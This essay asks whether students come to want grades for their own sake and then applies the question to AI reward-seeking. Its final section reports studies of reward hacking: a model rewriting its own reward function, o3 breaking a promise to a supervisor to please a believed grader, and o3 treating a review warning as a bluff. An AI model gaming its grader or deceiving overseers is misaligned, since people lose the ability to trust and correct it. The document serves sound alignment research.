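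A student may also want the A as an end and feel good because she got it. Football supporters are happy when their team wins, but they don't usually support it in order to be happy. If grades work like this, students' self-esteem rises on days with good grades because they got what they wanted, which doesn't explain why they wanted it. But supporters whose team loses are miserable without thinking that they themselves are failures. Judging by their answers to the Rosenberg scale, the students who staked most on their studies came closer to thinking that. A simple desire for As would explain their disappointment but not why they thought less of themselves.

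The three possibilities lead to different predictions. The table assumes that the student has no practical use for the grade.

| | The A is a means to self-esteem | The A is part of what she thinks makes her worthwhile | The A is an end |
|---|---|---|---|
| **She starts to feel good about herself for another reason, such as success in a sport** | Works less for As | Works as hard as before | Works as hard as before |
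| **She stops judging herself by how she does at school** | Loses interest in As | Loses interest in As | Still wants As |

The first row may be hard to test on students who can feel good about themselves only by doing well at school. Success in a sport wouldn't make them feel that way, so they would keep working for As even if they valued an A only as a means to feeling good about themselves.

For students who stake a lot of their self-worth on school, the evidence fits the first two possibilities better than the third, but nobody seems to have tested the first two against each other. The difference affects whether these students value grades terminally. A student who wants an A only for the good feeling it brings values it instrumentally, but if she thinks being a straight-A student is part of what makes her worthwhile, she values it terminally. This would still differ from the accountant's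 terminal value, because she would lose it if she changed her mind about what makes a person worthwhile.

Researchers could look for students who change how much of their self-worth they stake on academic competence. There must be some, because the correlations over eight and a half months were high but not perfect. If students who came to stake less also stopped working for grades that had no outside use, they probably hadn't wanted those grades as an end. If they kept working for them, and habit didn't explain it, self-worth would no longer be a good explanation of their effort.

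## How can something wanted as a means come to be wanted for itself?

A child with her first report card has no reason to prefer an A to a C except what adults have told her about them. If she later wants As that bring her nothing, she must have developed that desire since then. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed several ways this could happen, usually when writing about money or food. Depending on the account, once grades no longer bring her anything else, she may go on wanting them, gradually lose interest, or stop wanting them as soon as someone gets her to think about what they are for.

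### Mill on money

In *Of What Sort Of Proof The Principle Of Utility Is Susceptible*, the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism*, the philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, and that people want it for what it buys. But they associate it with those things for so long that they can come to desire it intensely for itself. He thought the wish to have money could even grow while the wish to spend it declined.

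Mill thought people could come to love virtue as part of their happiness and not just as a means to it, and he used money to explain how. He also argued that happiness is the only desirable thing because it is the only thing people desire. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica*, Moore called Mill's admissions about virtue and money a "naked and glaring contradiction" of that argument. Mill's defence was that people who want money for itself want it as part of happiness. This is hard to reconcile with his definition of happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, since money is neither. But Moore's objection is to Mill's theory of what is good, so Mill could still be right that people come to want money for itself.

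Like money, an A is worth little apart from what it brings. If a student's As come with praise, treats and a place in the top set for ten years, then on Mill's account she could end up wanting the As even without the rest. Mill offered no experiment to support this, and it is hard to learn much from a miser. Someone who hoards money may be afraid of poverty, so the money is still useful to him even if he never spends it.

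### Motives that outlive their origins

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, the psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) argued that most adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them, just as a tree no longer depends on its seed. A man who first went to sea to earn a living may become a wealthy banker and still long for the sea. A good workman can't bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when his high standards lose him money. A student may take a subject because it is compulsory, because it pleases his parents or because the class meets at a convenient hour, and end up absorbed in it for life.

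That student has come to love the subject, not the grade. In the effort model, *l* has risen and *t* has not changed. The workman is more like a student who wants to have earned an A, though the workman would be content to know that the job was good, without a grade to confirm it.

Allport supported his examples with research on animals and factory workers. Rats that had learned a habit when hungry often carried on with it when full. Other rats that had learned a long, difficult path to a goal kept using it for a time after learning an easy short cut. Factory workers who had sped up for a special incentive kept up the pace after the incentive ended. Of his cases, this is the closest to a student who keeps working after a college has accepted her. But most of this evidence concerns habits, and some of the habits were temporary. In one experiment, researchers irritated rats' ears, and a month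 after the experiment began, the rats were still cleaning their ears unusually often even though they had healed. Allport acknowledged that the experiment didn't show whether the habit was permanent.

The psychologist William McDougall had already objected to an earlier version of the idea. He argued that if practising something could turn it into a motive, people should be most driven to do what they do best, yet people who have walked and dressed themselves for decades rarely do either for its own sake. Allport replied that a skill drives people only while they are still learning it. A toddler walks for the sake of walking, and a new driver is eager to drive, but the eagerness goes once the skill is automatic. In his view, art and science hold people's interest for life because nobody finishes learning them. He also cited experiments in which people returned to interrupted tasks despite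 considerable opposition, and remembered them better than tasks they had completed.

Allport didn't apply this to grades, but it implies that a student in the middle of a chemistry course would want to finish it well even after a college has accepted her, because the course is an unfinished task. It also implies that a student who always gets As easily would lose interest in them, as adults lose interest in walking. His reply makes a lifelong love of chemistry easier to explain than a lifelong love of As, because there is always more chemistry to learn but no grade above an A.

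### Tokens that buy grapes

Psychologists have a simpler account, called conditioned reinforcement. If an animal repeatedly gets a worthless object together with food, the object becomes a reward. John Wolfe tested this with chimpanzees at Yale in the 1930s. According to Natural History's *Payday for Primates* (1947), a popular account of the research, he trained six young chimpanzees to put white poker chips into a vending machine that gave them one grape per chip. He then gave them a second machine, where they had to lift a heavy handle to earn chips. They worked for chips as readily as for grapes. A more recent summary of the experiment, in *Evolutionary origins of money categorization and exchange* (De Petrillo, Caroli and colleagues, 2019), reports that three chimpanzees did about as well for tokens as for food, while a fourth did better for food.

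Wolfe also gave them brass slugs that fitted the slot but bought nothing. The chimpanzees grabbed both kinds at first, but within a few days they were ignoring the slugs, and they wouldn't lift the handle to earn them.

Two of Wolfe's other results suggest that the chimpanzees valued the chips as a means. DeFulio (2014) describes a test in which yellow chips bought water and black ones bought peanuts. After sixteen hours without food or without water, all three animals generally preferred the chips that bought whichever they had gone without. In another test, a male called Moos could lift a handle to earn as many chips as he liked in ten minutes. When he started with none, he nearly always lifted it at least 100 times, and once he collected 185 chips. When he started with 30, he lifted it 13 times. If he had wanted the chips for themselves, already having plenty wouldn't have slowed him down.

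If pairing with food gives a token its value, the value should disappear when the pairing ends. Psychologists often describe this kind of learning with a rule in which the value moves part of the way towards the latest payoff each time:

new value = old value + *a* × (payoff − old value).

If *a* is 1/4 and a token worth 4 stops buying anything, its value falls to 3 after one unrewarded exchange, 2.25 after two, and about 0.2 after ten.

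De Petrillo and colleagues tested how six capuchin monkeys, which had exchanged tokens for food in earlier studies, responded when one familiar kind of token no longer earned them food. The experimenter kept asking for that token but gave nothing in return. All six monkeys eventually stopped handing it over, though some took more sessions than others. The researchers then scattered four kinds of object on the floor, ten of each, and asked for one every 15 seconds. The monkeys mostly handed over the two kinds they could exchange for food, including one they had only recently learned about. They offered the tokens that no longer earned food no more often than objects that had never earned any.

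This fits the prediction of fading, but a monkey that had become fond of a token for its own sake might also refuse to give it away. A more informative test would be whether the monkeys would work to get tokens that no longer bought food. Wolfe's chimpanzees wouldn't work for the slugs, but the slugs had never bought them anything.

Some animals do go on trading for nothing. Trader, a capuchin whom two other psychologists studied in the 1930s, sometimes handed over yellow chips, which were worth nothing, and green chips, which bought bread he refused to eat. Natural History joked that he must have liked making deals. *Carrion Crows and Azure-Winged Magpies Show No Prosocial Tendencies* describes birds that pushed other objects through the wire when they had no tokens, although this never earned them food. Researchers who saw similar behaviour in ravens and capuchins have suggested that the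 animals exchange things for the sake of exchanging. If so, they came to value the activity rather than the token. The human equivalent would be a student who enjoys revising and sitting exams and doesn't much mind what grade she gets.

Students' interest in grades may fade much more slowly than the capuchins' interest in tokens. The monkeys normally got food immediately, so they could soon tell that something had changed, but most As bring a student no immediate reward. If an A brings her a reward one time in four, at random, five As in a row will all go unrewarded about 24% of the time even when nothing has changed, so she can learn little from such a run. Her interest could last for years without being permanent, and a researcher who followed her for one year might think she valued As for themselves.

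### Points and ice cream

People sometimes pursue tokens at the expense of what the tokens buy. Beran and Parrish (2021), in *Non-human primate token use shows possibilities but also limitations*, describe a similar tendency in two of ten capuchins, which preferred more tokens even when they got less food, choosing two tokens worth one piece each over a single token worth three. Four others made the opposite mistake and chose the three-piece token even over four or five one-piece tokens. Beran and Parrish take this as evidence that monkeys find it hard to combine the number of tokens with their value.

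Christopher Hsee and three colleagues found something similar in people. Their 2003 paper, *Medium Maximization*, uses "medium" to mean a token, such as points or money, that people get as the immediate reward for their effort and can trade for something they want. AcaWiki's summary of the paper describes one of the experiments. Some students chose between working for six minutes to get a gallon of vanilla ice cream and working for seven minutes to get a gallon of pistachio. Vanilla is generally more popular, and about three-quarters chose the shorter task. Other students had the same choice, but earned 60 points for six minutes or 100 points for seven. They could exchange 50 to 99 points for vanilla, but needed 100 for pistachio. More than half of this group chose the longer task, so the points changed the choice of at least a quarter of the students.

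These students probably didn't want the points for themselves. They had only just heard of the points, which were worthless outside the experiment, and they exchanged them for ice cream. Hsee argues that the points created an illusion of advantage. The longer task earned about 14 points a minute and the shorter one only 10, so the longer task looked more rewarding. The students knew what the points would get them, but they seem to have compared the numbers and not thought enough about the ice cream.

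Hsee describes two other illusions, and grades could produce both. A medium can make an uncertain result feel certain. A student who writes a good exam gets her A, but the job she hopes the A will lead to may go to someone else. A medium can also hide diminishing returns. If each hour of work earns 10 points, and the first 10 points buy $10 worth of goods, the next 10 buy $5 worth and the next 10 buy $2 worth, then someone who wants at least $4 an hour should stop after two hours. But if she watches only her points, the third hour looks as good as the first. A student who raises her average from 3.8 to 3.9 when every programme she wants requires a 3.5 may be making the same mistake.

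If people pursue a medium by mistake, they should stop when they think about what they want from it. Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013) describes a later series of experiments that tested something close to this, with chocolates and jokes in place of points. People listened to pleasant piano music and could interrupt it with an unpleasant noise to earn chocolates, which they had to eat before leaving or lose. Those who earned a chocolate for every 20 noises earned 10.7 on average and ate 4.3, so they sat through well over a hundred noises for chocolate they didn't eat.

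*Overearning* (Hsee, Zhang and colleagues, 2013), the original report, attributes this to "mindless accumulation", a tendency to keep earning until one is tired. Tiredness can't be the whole explanation, though, because people who needed fewer noises to earn each chocolate stopped sooner. They stopped at about 214 noises, while people who needed 120 noises for each chocolate sat through about 300 and earned 2.5 chocolates. Still, the first group didn't cut back nearly enough to avoid overearning.

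In a second experiment, people earned jokes that they then had to read within three minutes. They would have been happiest with about 6.6 jokes. Those who started work right away earned 11.3, but those who were first asked how many they wanted earned 6.9 and were significantly happier at the end. If these people had wanted to pile up jokes for the sake of it, the question shouldn't have made much difference.

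Given these results, a mistake about means is the better explanation of what happened in the laboratory, but the results don't show that students who chase grades are making the same mistake. Seven minutes is too short a time to grow attached to points, while students have ten years or more to grow attached to grades. A student may begin by chasing marks because she isn't thinking about what they are for, and later come to want them through the kind of association Mill described, and by then the question might have no effect on her.

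### From pressure to endorsement

Ryan and Deci's self-determination theory describes how people come to act willingly on demands that began with someone else, which they call internalisation. They distinguish four degrees of internalisation, and a student's reasons for revising can illustrate each.

With external regulation, a student revises because her parents will take away her phone if she fails, or pay her if she does well. With introjected regulation, nobody needs to threaten or pay her, because she would feel guilty if she didn't revise and feels proud when she does. The girl who studied biology to live up to her family's standards is at this stage. With identified regulation, she has decided the work is worth doing, perhaps because she wants to be a doctor and doctors need biology. With integrated regulation, that decision also fits her other values and her idea of who she is. Students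 don't have to go through the stages in order, and many never get past guilt. Ryan and Deci think people internalise a demand more fully when others explain the reasons for it and leave them some choice.

The theory predicts that each student will respond differently when the reward ends. If her parents stop paying, the student who worked for the money stops working. The one who worked out of guilt carries on, even when alone, for as long as she would feel guilty about stopping. The future doctor keeps studying biology because she needs the knowledge, but she can ignore a grade that medical schools won't see.

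Full internalisation differs from terminal value. The future doctor endorses her work wholeheartedly and still does it as a means to a career. Someone could want a grade as an end and be ashamed of wanting it, like a man who can't help caring how many people like his photographs. The theory is therefore more useful for predicting whether students will keep working than for finding out whether they want the grade for itself. The school questionnaire based on it, which never mentions good grades, has the same limitation.

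### Value capture

In all of these accounts, grades start out as a way to get something else. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen looks at numbers that start out as measures of something a person already cares about. He calls the process that can follow value capture, and the Prindle Institute's *Do Grades Make Our Lives Worse?* sets out its four steps: a person's values are at first rich and subtle; she meets simplified versions of them, often in numbers; these take over in her reasoning and motivation; and her life gets worse. For example, someone who wants to be healthier gets a Fitbit, starts aiming for 10,000 steps a day and neglects every other kind of exercise.

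Nguyen thinks that this happens at school, where students arrive wanting knowledge and leave focused on their GPA. According to the article, this might happen because a grade is often the most concrete feedback a student gets and stays on record after the course is over. A grade also leaves a lot out. A slightly lower grade in a very hard class can represent better work than a higher one in an easy class, but a student who watches her average will prefer the higher grade.

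Measures of effort could miss value capture entirely. A student who went from *l* = 5 and *t* = 0 to *l* = 1 and *t* = 4 would still put in 5 units of graded work, apart from whatever she does for the credential. The difference would show in what she chooses to work on. The article describes its author getting very stressed in hard courses and slacking off in easy ones where an A was safe, which is how someone would behave if she cared about the letter more than the subject.

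Someone who doubts that value capture is common at school could question three of the steps. Many students go to school because the law or their parents make them, and may have no rich love of learning for a number to replace. Students who do love learning may focus on their GPA for good practical reasons. The article mentions jobs and places on selective programmes as part of the explanation, and a student who maximises her GPA to get into law school can care about knowledge as much as before. The change also may not make a student's life worse, since one who finds "become educated" too vague to act on may learn more by aiming for a B+.

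The doubt about practical reasons is the most serious, because it applies to almost every student who seems to fit Nguyen's description. Students at Cornell gave up courses they preferred in order to get higher grades, as value capture would predict, but those grades also went on their transcripts. To show that grades had captured a student's values, one would have to find that she still chose the easier A when nobody else would see the grade.

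### Persistence, fading or collapse

The table shows what each account predicts for a student who keeps getting grades that no longer bring her anything.

| | Over the following years | If someone asks what the grades are for |
|---|---|---|
| **Functional autonomy** | Keeps working for them while they are still a challenge | Carries on |
| **Conditioned reinforcement** | Gradually loses interest | Carries on for now |
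| **Medium maximisation** | Keeps working for them while she doesn't think about it | Stops |
| **Guilt and pride** | Keeps working while her pride depends on it | Carries on, perhaps reluctantly |
| **Value capture** | Keeps working, and prefers easy As | Remembers why she came, or finds that she no longer cares |

Most of these students would look the same for the first term, which is about as long as many studies of effort last. Researchers could distinguish conditioned reinforcement from the rest by following the students for longer, and could identify medium maximisation by asking a well-chosen question.

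Researchers have mainly observed that students keep working when grades seem to matter less for college or jobs, as did the Chilean students who thought they had a college place and the MBA students who hid their grades from employers. But those students may still have had practical reasons to work, and so may the students in Hanoi who worked for a rank.

None of these studies followed the same students for long enough to see whether their interest in grades faded. Academic work at Wharton fell over four years, but an MBA takes only two, so all the students who were there at the start had left by the end. The fall therefore can't show that any one student lost interest. It may show that a school's customs take a few years to adjust.

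The prediction of collapse is also untested for grades. The closest result is the simulation in which Chilean students worked less once they had accurate beliefs. But those students had been wrong about the facts, whereas the students who chose pistachio knew the facts and didn't dwell on them. The Prindle Institute article offers a little evidence against collapse in its first-person account of disapproving of the pull of grades, trying to overcome it and never managing to. But that is one person's recollection, from a time when the grades presumably still counted.

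Allport's strongest example was a former sailor who has become a banker but still longs for the sea. The equivalent for grades would be a graduate who misses being graded and takes courses to get more As. The retired accountant with his Latin fits that description, but he is a hypothetical example.

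## What can students tell us about whether AI systems come to pursue reward?

AI developers also train their systems with something like grades, the rewards that automated graders give to a model's outputs. In reinforcement learning, a training algorithm uses these rewards to adjust the model, making highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Some researchers expect models to start aiming at the reward itself, as a student might come to want As for their own sake. Others think this misunderstands what reward does.

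### What reward does to a model

Suppose a model answers a question with either A or B, and the probability that it answers A is

*p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ),

where *s* is a number stored inside the model and e is about 2.72. One standard training rule adds *a* × reward × (1 − *p*) to *s* after the model answers A, where *a* sets the speed of learning. If *s* starts at 0, the model answers A half the time. With *a* = 1 and a reward of 1, a single A raises *s* to 0.5 and the probability of another A to 62%. The reward appears in the rule that changes *s* but not in the formula that produces the answer, so the model can learn to answer A without ever seeing the number.

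*Utility ≠ Reward*, an essay based on a 2019 talk, concludes that a model trained to get reward is not necessarily trying to get it. In its hypothetical example, a model learns to find the exit in mazes where the exit is always red. In new mazes with blue exits and red objects, the model might skilfully navigate to the red objects, because going to the exit and going to red things earned the same reward during training.

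The essay also claims that a model can't pursue something it has no direct access to, which seems too strong. People work for a reputation after death that they will never observe, because they have the idea of it. A language model learns from a huge amount of text before reinforcement learning begins, so it may have the idea of reward too.

### Turner's argument and his test

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner (2022) argued that reinforcement learning probably won't produce agents that care mainly about their reward. He imagined a trainer who presses a reward button whenever an AI puts trash in a bin. At that moment the AI is presumably processing where the trash is and how to grab it, so the reward strengthens those processes. If the AI later works out what the button does, it has no reason to seize the button, because training never strengthened a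 tendency to act in order to get it pressed.

Many people argue that training selects for whatever gets the most reward. Turner answers that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward, such as trash ending up in the bin. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people care about other things.

He allows for an exception when someone eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be. The reward in her brain then strengthens that thought as well, and she may increasingly act for the sake of reward. The argument therefore depends on what happens inside a model when it receives the reward.

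Turner also proposed a test that counts an agent as a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. Similarly, a student might choose between getting an A in chemistry without learning any and learning chemistry without getting a grade. If she takes the A, she cares more about the grade and what it brings than about the learning. But she might want the A only to get into medical school, just as a model might choose reward only to protect some other goal. Turner's test therefore shows whether an agent prefers the reward to the task, but not whether it values the reward for itself.

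Since 2022, AI models have often earned high scores in ways their developers didn't intend, for example by writing a program that just returns the answers the tests check for. Developers call this reward hacking, and some readers took it as evidence against Turner. He replied that the term covers two things. A model that returns the expected answers is exploiting a badly designed test, while one that overwrites its reward function, the program that calculates its reward, is pursuing the reward itself. Almost all the cases researchers had seen were of the first kind. In an Anthropic experiment designed to lead Claude step by step towards changing its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

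A model that never tampers with its reward may still choose its actions to get a high one. Similarly, a student who memorises last year's exam answers may want an A just as badly as one who breaks into the registrar's computer to change a grade, but have more scruples or fewer computer skills.

Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022. One reason is that language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen their reasoning about it. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a model that reliably chooses reward over the task and tries to manipulate the reward signal.

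### Evidence that models follow their graders

Researchers at OpenAI reported in March 2026 that the company's o3 model reasoned more about how it was being graded or monitored as reinforcement learning went on. They examined versions saved before any safety training, using tests of whether the model behaves as its developers intend. These tests weren't part of its training, but the share of cases in which the model recognised such a test in its written reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6%. It also searched its working files for a grader more often.

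A model's written reasoning is weak evidence of its motives, since "I want a high score" can just mean "I want to do this well." Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about their graders and observed how the models behaved. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented articles and other documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing a task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, which it turned out to need for the task. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

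| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early in training** | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| **Late in training** | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

If the documents had only made the model think more about promises, both copies should have changed in the same way. General obedience to authority is also an unlikely explanation. In similar tests of coding style, the late version leaned towards the grader more than the early one did, but there was little such change when users were in conflict with OpenAI's leadership.

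The method also gave sensible results on models whose training the researchers knew about. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a model to reward-hack increased the gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in one coding test.

This is strong evidence that some models act on what they think their grader wants, at least before safety training. It doesn't quite match Turner's choice, because the model that broke its promise also completed the task. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026) describes a closer match, in which a user asks for one kind of number, such as an even one, while a stray line of text hints that odd numbers score higher. The late version of o3 followed the hint more often than the early version or the released product. It did so when the hint mentioned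 a "score" or "grade", but not when it mentioned a "cost" or "loss".

The late version sometimes followed the hint even when told that nobody wanted this. When told that a person would review its reasoning, it sometimes reasoned that the warning was a bluff. That looks like wanting the score more than to help. But the model also had elaborate theories about what its testers really wanted, so it may have taken the hint to be the real instruction. One of the test's creators concluded that nobody could yet tell what kind of motive the model had.

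### Ends, means and other things to seek

*Fitness-Seekers*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that reward is only one of several things a model might seek for similar reasons. A model might want a high reward for the whole task or for its current action alone, or it might want developers to keep using it, even if that means giving up some reward. The group calls all of these fitness-seeking. Similarly, a student might want a high grade in the course, a high mark on today's quiz, or just to stay enrolled.

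Researchers disagree about whether a model would more easily come to want reward as an end or as a means. Redwood Research points out that a model with some other long-term goal has to reason each time that a high reward will serve that goal. If this extra reasoning never changes what the model does in training, it may disappear, leaving a model that just wants reward. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thinks a model is more likely to acquire other goals first and then pursue reward as a strategy, because strategies change more easily than final goals. He also allows that the strategy could gradually become a goal, as Mill thought happened with money.

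The group suggests using "honest tests" to find out whether a model pursues reward. Developers would truthfully offer the model control over its own training in a sealed environment. If it pursued only its current reward, it would set the reward to the maximum, even though the developers would see this and might not release the model. A model trying to stay in use would be more careful. This resembles offering a student an A on the condition that she gives up her college place, which she would accept only if she wanted the A more.

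### The spillway proposal

Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* (2026) uses students as a model for a motive that developers might create on purpose. If flawed grading rewards cheating, the group would prefer the cheating to come from a fairly harmless desire rather than, say, a wish for long-term power. The term "spillway" comes from the channel that lets excess water escape safely from a dam.

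Before reinforcement learning, developers would teach the model to want a high score on its current task for its own sake. Later, when the model worked for users, the developers would guarantee it the maximum score as long as it made an honest attempt. Cheating would then gain it nothing, and its other motives, which the developers hope are good, could guide it. Redwood Research compares this desire to hunger, which stops distracting people once they have eaten.

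The score would not be a number stored anywhere. The group explains this by describing students who want to deserve good grades, whatever the teacher writes down. If the teacher mistakenly records too low a grade, such a student is still proud of having done everything the teacher was looking for.

This student seems a poor example of someone who would be satisfied with a guaranteed grade. She wants to have earned her A, so she would have nothing to be proud of if the teacher announced that every paper would get one. A student who wanted any A would be content with the announcement but would mind if the teacher recorded a B. The proposal needs an AI model that accepts any marking scheme, even one that gives every answer full marks, and doesn't care what anyone records. Developers may be able to train a model to have this motive, but the example doesn't show that students have it.

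College admission satisfies a student's wish for a credential, but she can still get a better or worse grade. The fall in effort after admission therefore doesn't show that satisfying a desire for the grade itself would remove that desire's influence. The student with *c* = 5, *t* = 2 and *l* = 1 puts in 3 units of effort once she has a place. If her school guaranteed her an A in the course, her work couldn't affect the grade or anything it brought her, so *c* and *t* would both drop out and she would put in 1 unit. No student in the studies of admission or hidden grades was guaranteed a top grade, so those studies can't show whether the proposal would work.

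The calculation does show how much the proposal depends on *l*, here the model's interest in doing the work properly. Redwood Research worries that this interest might not survive training, and that a model with a guaranteed score might stop checking its work or retrying after a failure. Developers could offer extra points for effort, but that would bring back the reason to cheat. A guarantee also wouldn't stop cheating that had become automatic, much as a student may keep cramming out of habit after her grades stop mattering. The group was still running its first experiments when it published the idea.

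A guarantee might also not last. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that one copy of a model could develop a more ambitious goal while working and pass it on to others, for example through shared memory. Models might stop believing promises about their scores if they learned that developers had lied before.

### When the reward itself confuses means with ends

Developers can cause a related problem by rewarding a step towards a goal as well as the goal. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) use an example with three states: a waiting state with a reward of 0, an intermediate step with a reward of −1, and a goal with a large reward. An agent has to pass through the step to reach the goal. It then returns to the waiting state, which usually takes a long time to leave.

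Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the agent waits an average of 100 turns before each attempt. A full cycle then takes 102 turns and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 a turn. Now suppose the developers mistakenly give the intermediate step a reward of 5. Under the mistaken reward, the full cycle earns 105 in 102 turns, or about 1.03 a turn, but staying at the step earns 5 every turn. An agent that maximises the mistaken reward never goes on to the goal. Under the true reward, it loses 1 every turn, the worst possible result.

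Marklund and colleagues prove this more generally for their example. They describe a faulty reward function as a mixture,

(1 − *β*) × true reward + *β* × value,

where a state's value reflects the reward an agent can expect after reaching it. However small a share *β* is, the agent gets stuck at the step if the goal is valuable enough and the wait long enough. The danger comes from a goal that the agent can reach only rarely and a step that it can repeat freely.

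Something similar happened in an experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key. The agent had learned its reward function from human judgements that gave credit for getting close to the key. It stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

A student who attached a small value to each A might also get stuck enrolling in new courses, because she can earn As every term but can start a career only once. This shows that a small *t* could matter a great deal, but not that students or models acquire one. The proof also covers only the three-state example, and it assumes the agent maximises the reward function, which Turner says trained agents generally don't do.

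### How much the human case can show

Ngo argued that reward is a hard goal for a model to learn, partly because the model doesn't observe it while acting. Similarly, people find it easier to care about their children than about their genes. A critic replied that models can understand reward during training, whereas our ancestors knew nothing about genes.

They and others then disagreed about how much we can learn from the fact that people care about things other than reward. Suppose we start out 50% confident that reinforcement learning usually doesn't produce agents that care about reward. The critic thought that even if it usually does, evolution might have made people care about the outside world. If the chance of evolution doing so in that case was 80%, observing people can raise our confidence to at most 56%. Another participant put the chance at about 20%, which would allow a rise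 to 83%.

One reason for the lower figure is that someone who cared only about the pleasure of raising children might raise them just as well, so there would have been little selection against that motive. But such a parent would probably be less willing to die for them. The disagreement is about evolution, so better evidence about schools wouldn't resolve it.

Students are an even less direct guide, because a grade works differently from a reward. A student sees her grade, knows roughly what it can get her and decides how to respond. She can ignore a C, but a low reward changes a model's weights whether or not the model has any information about it. Students also start school with other goals, such as pleasing their parents and seeing their friends, and these continue to compete with grades. A model starts reinforcement learning with whatever it learned from text, including many stories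 about AI systems that pursue reward.

Grades may not be the right thing to compare with reward. In Turner's pizza example, the reward is a signal in the brain. An A is something in the world that may come to trigger that signal. A student who loves As would be like an AI that loves a tidy floor, since both would value something that came with reward. Proof that students love grades for themselves might therefore support Turner's theory. The comparison is closer when a model can see a score, as in the test with odd and even numbers.

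Because of these differences, even a clear finding about students should hardly change our estimate of how likely AI systems are to pursue reward. Suppose we start out 50% confident that trained models tend to pursue reward, and we think there is a 90% chance of finding students who want As for their own sake if models do and an 80% chance if they don't. Finding such students would raise our confidence to only 53%. Such a finding would show that a learner can come to value a measure of its performance for its own sake, but not how often training produces this in a model.

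Students are more useful as a source of experiments. The table gives AI versions of some of the comparisons that would separate students' motives.

| For a student | For a model | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| **A grade that nobody else will see** | It believes its score won't affect its training or use | If it still pursues the score, it may want it as an end, or do so out of habit |
| **Ungraded work that a college will look at** | It gets no score, but believes the work will decide whether developers keep using it | If it tries harder than when nothing depends on the work, it cares about staying in use |
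| **A guaranteed A** | It believes it will get the top score whatever it does | If it still cheats, the cheating isn't just a way to get a score |

Getting a model to believe any of this is difficult. Wellesley's students can read the college's policy and ask older students whether the college follows it, but a model that has learned to suspect it is being tested may treat every assurance as part of the test. Researchers could use invented documents, as Højmark and colleagues did, to convince one copy of a model that its score will affect its future training and another copy that it won't. They could then check whether both copies still pursue a high score.
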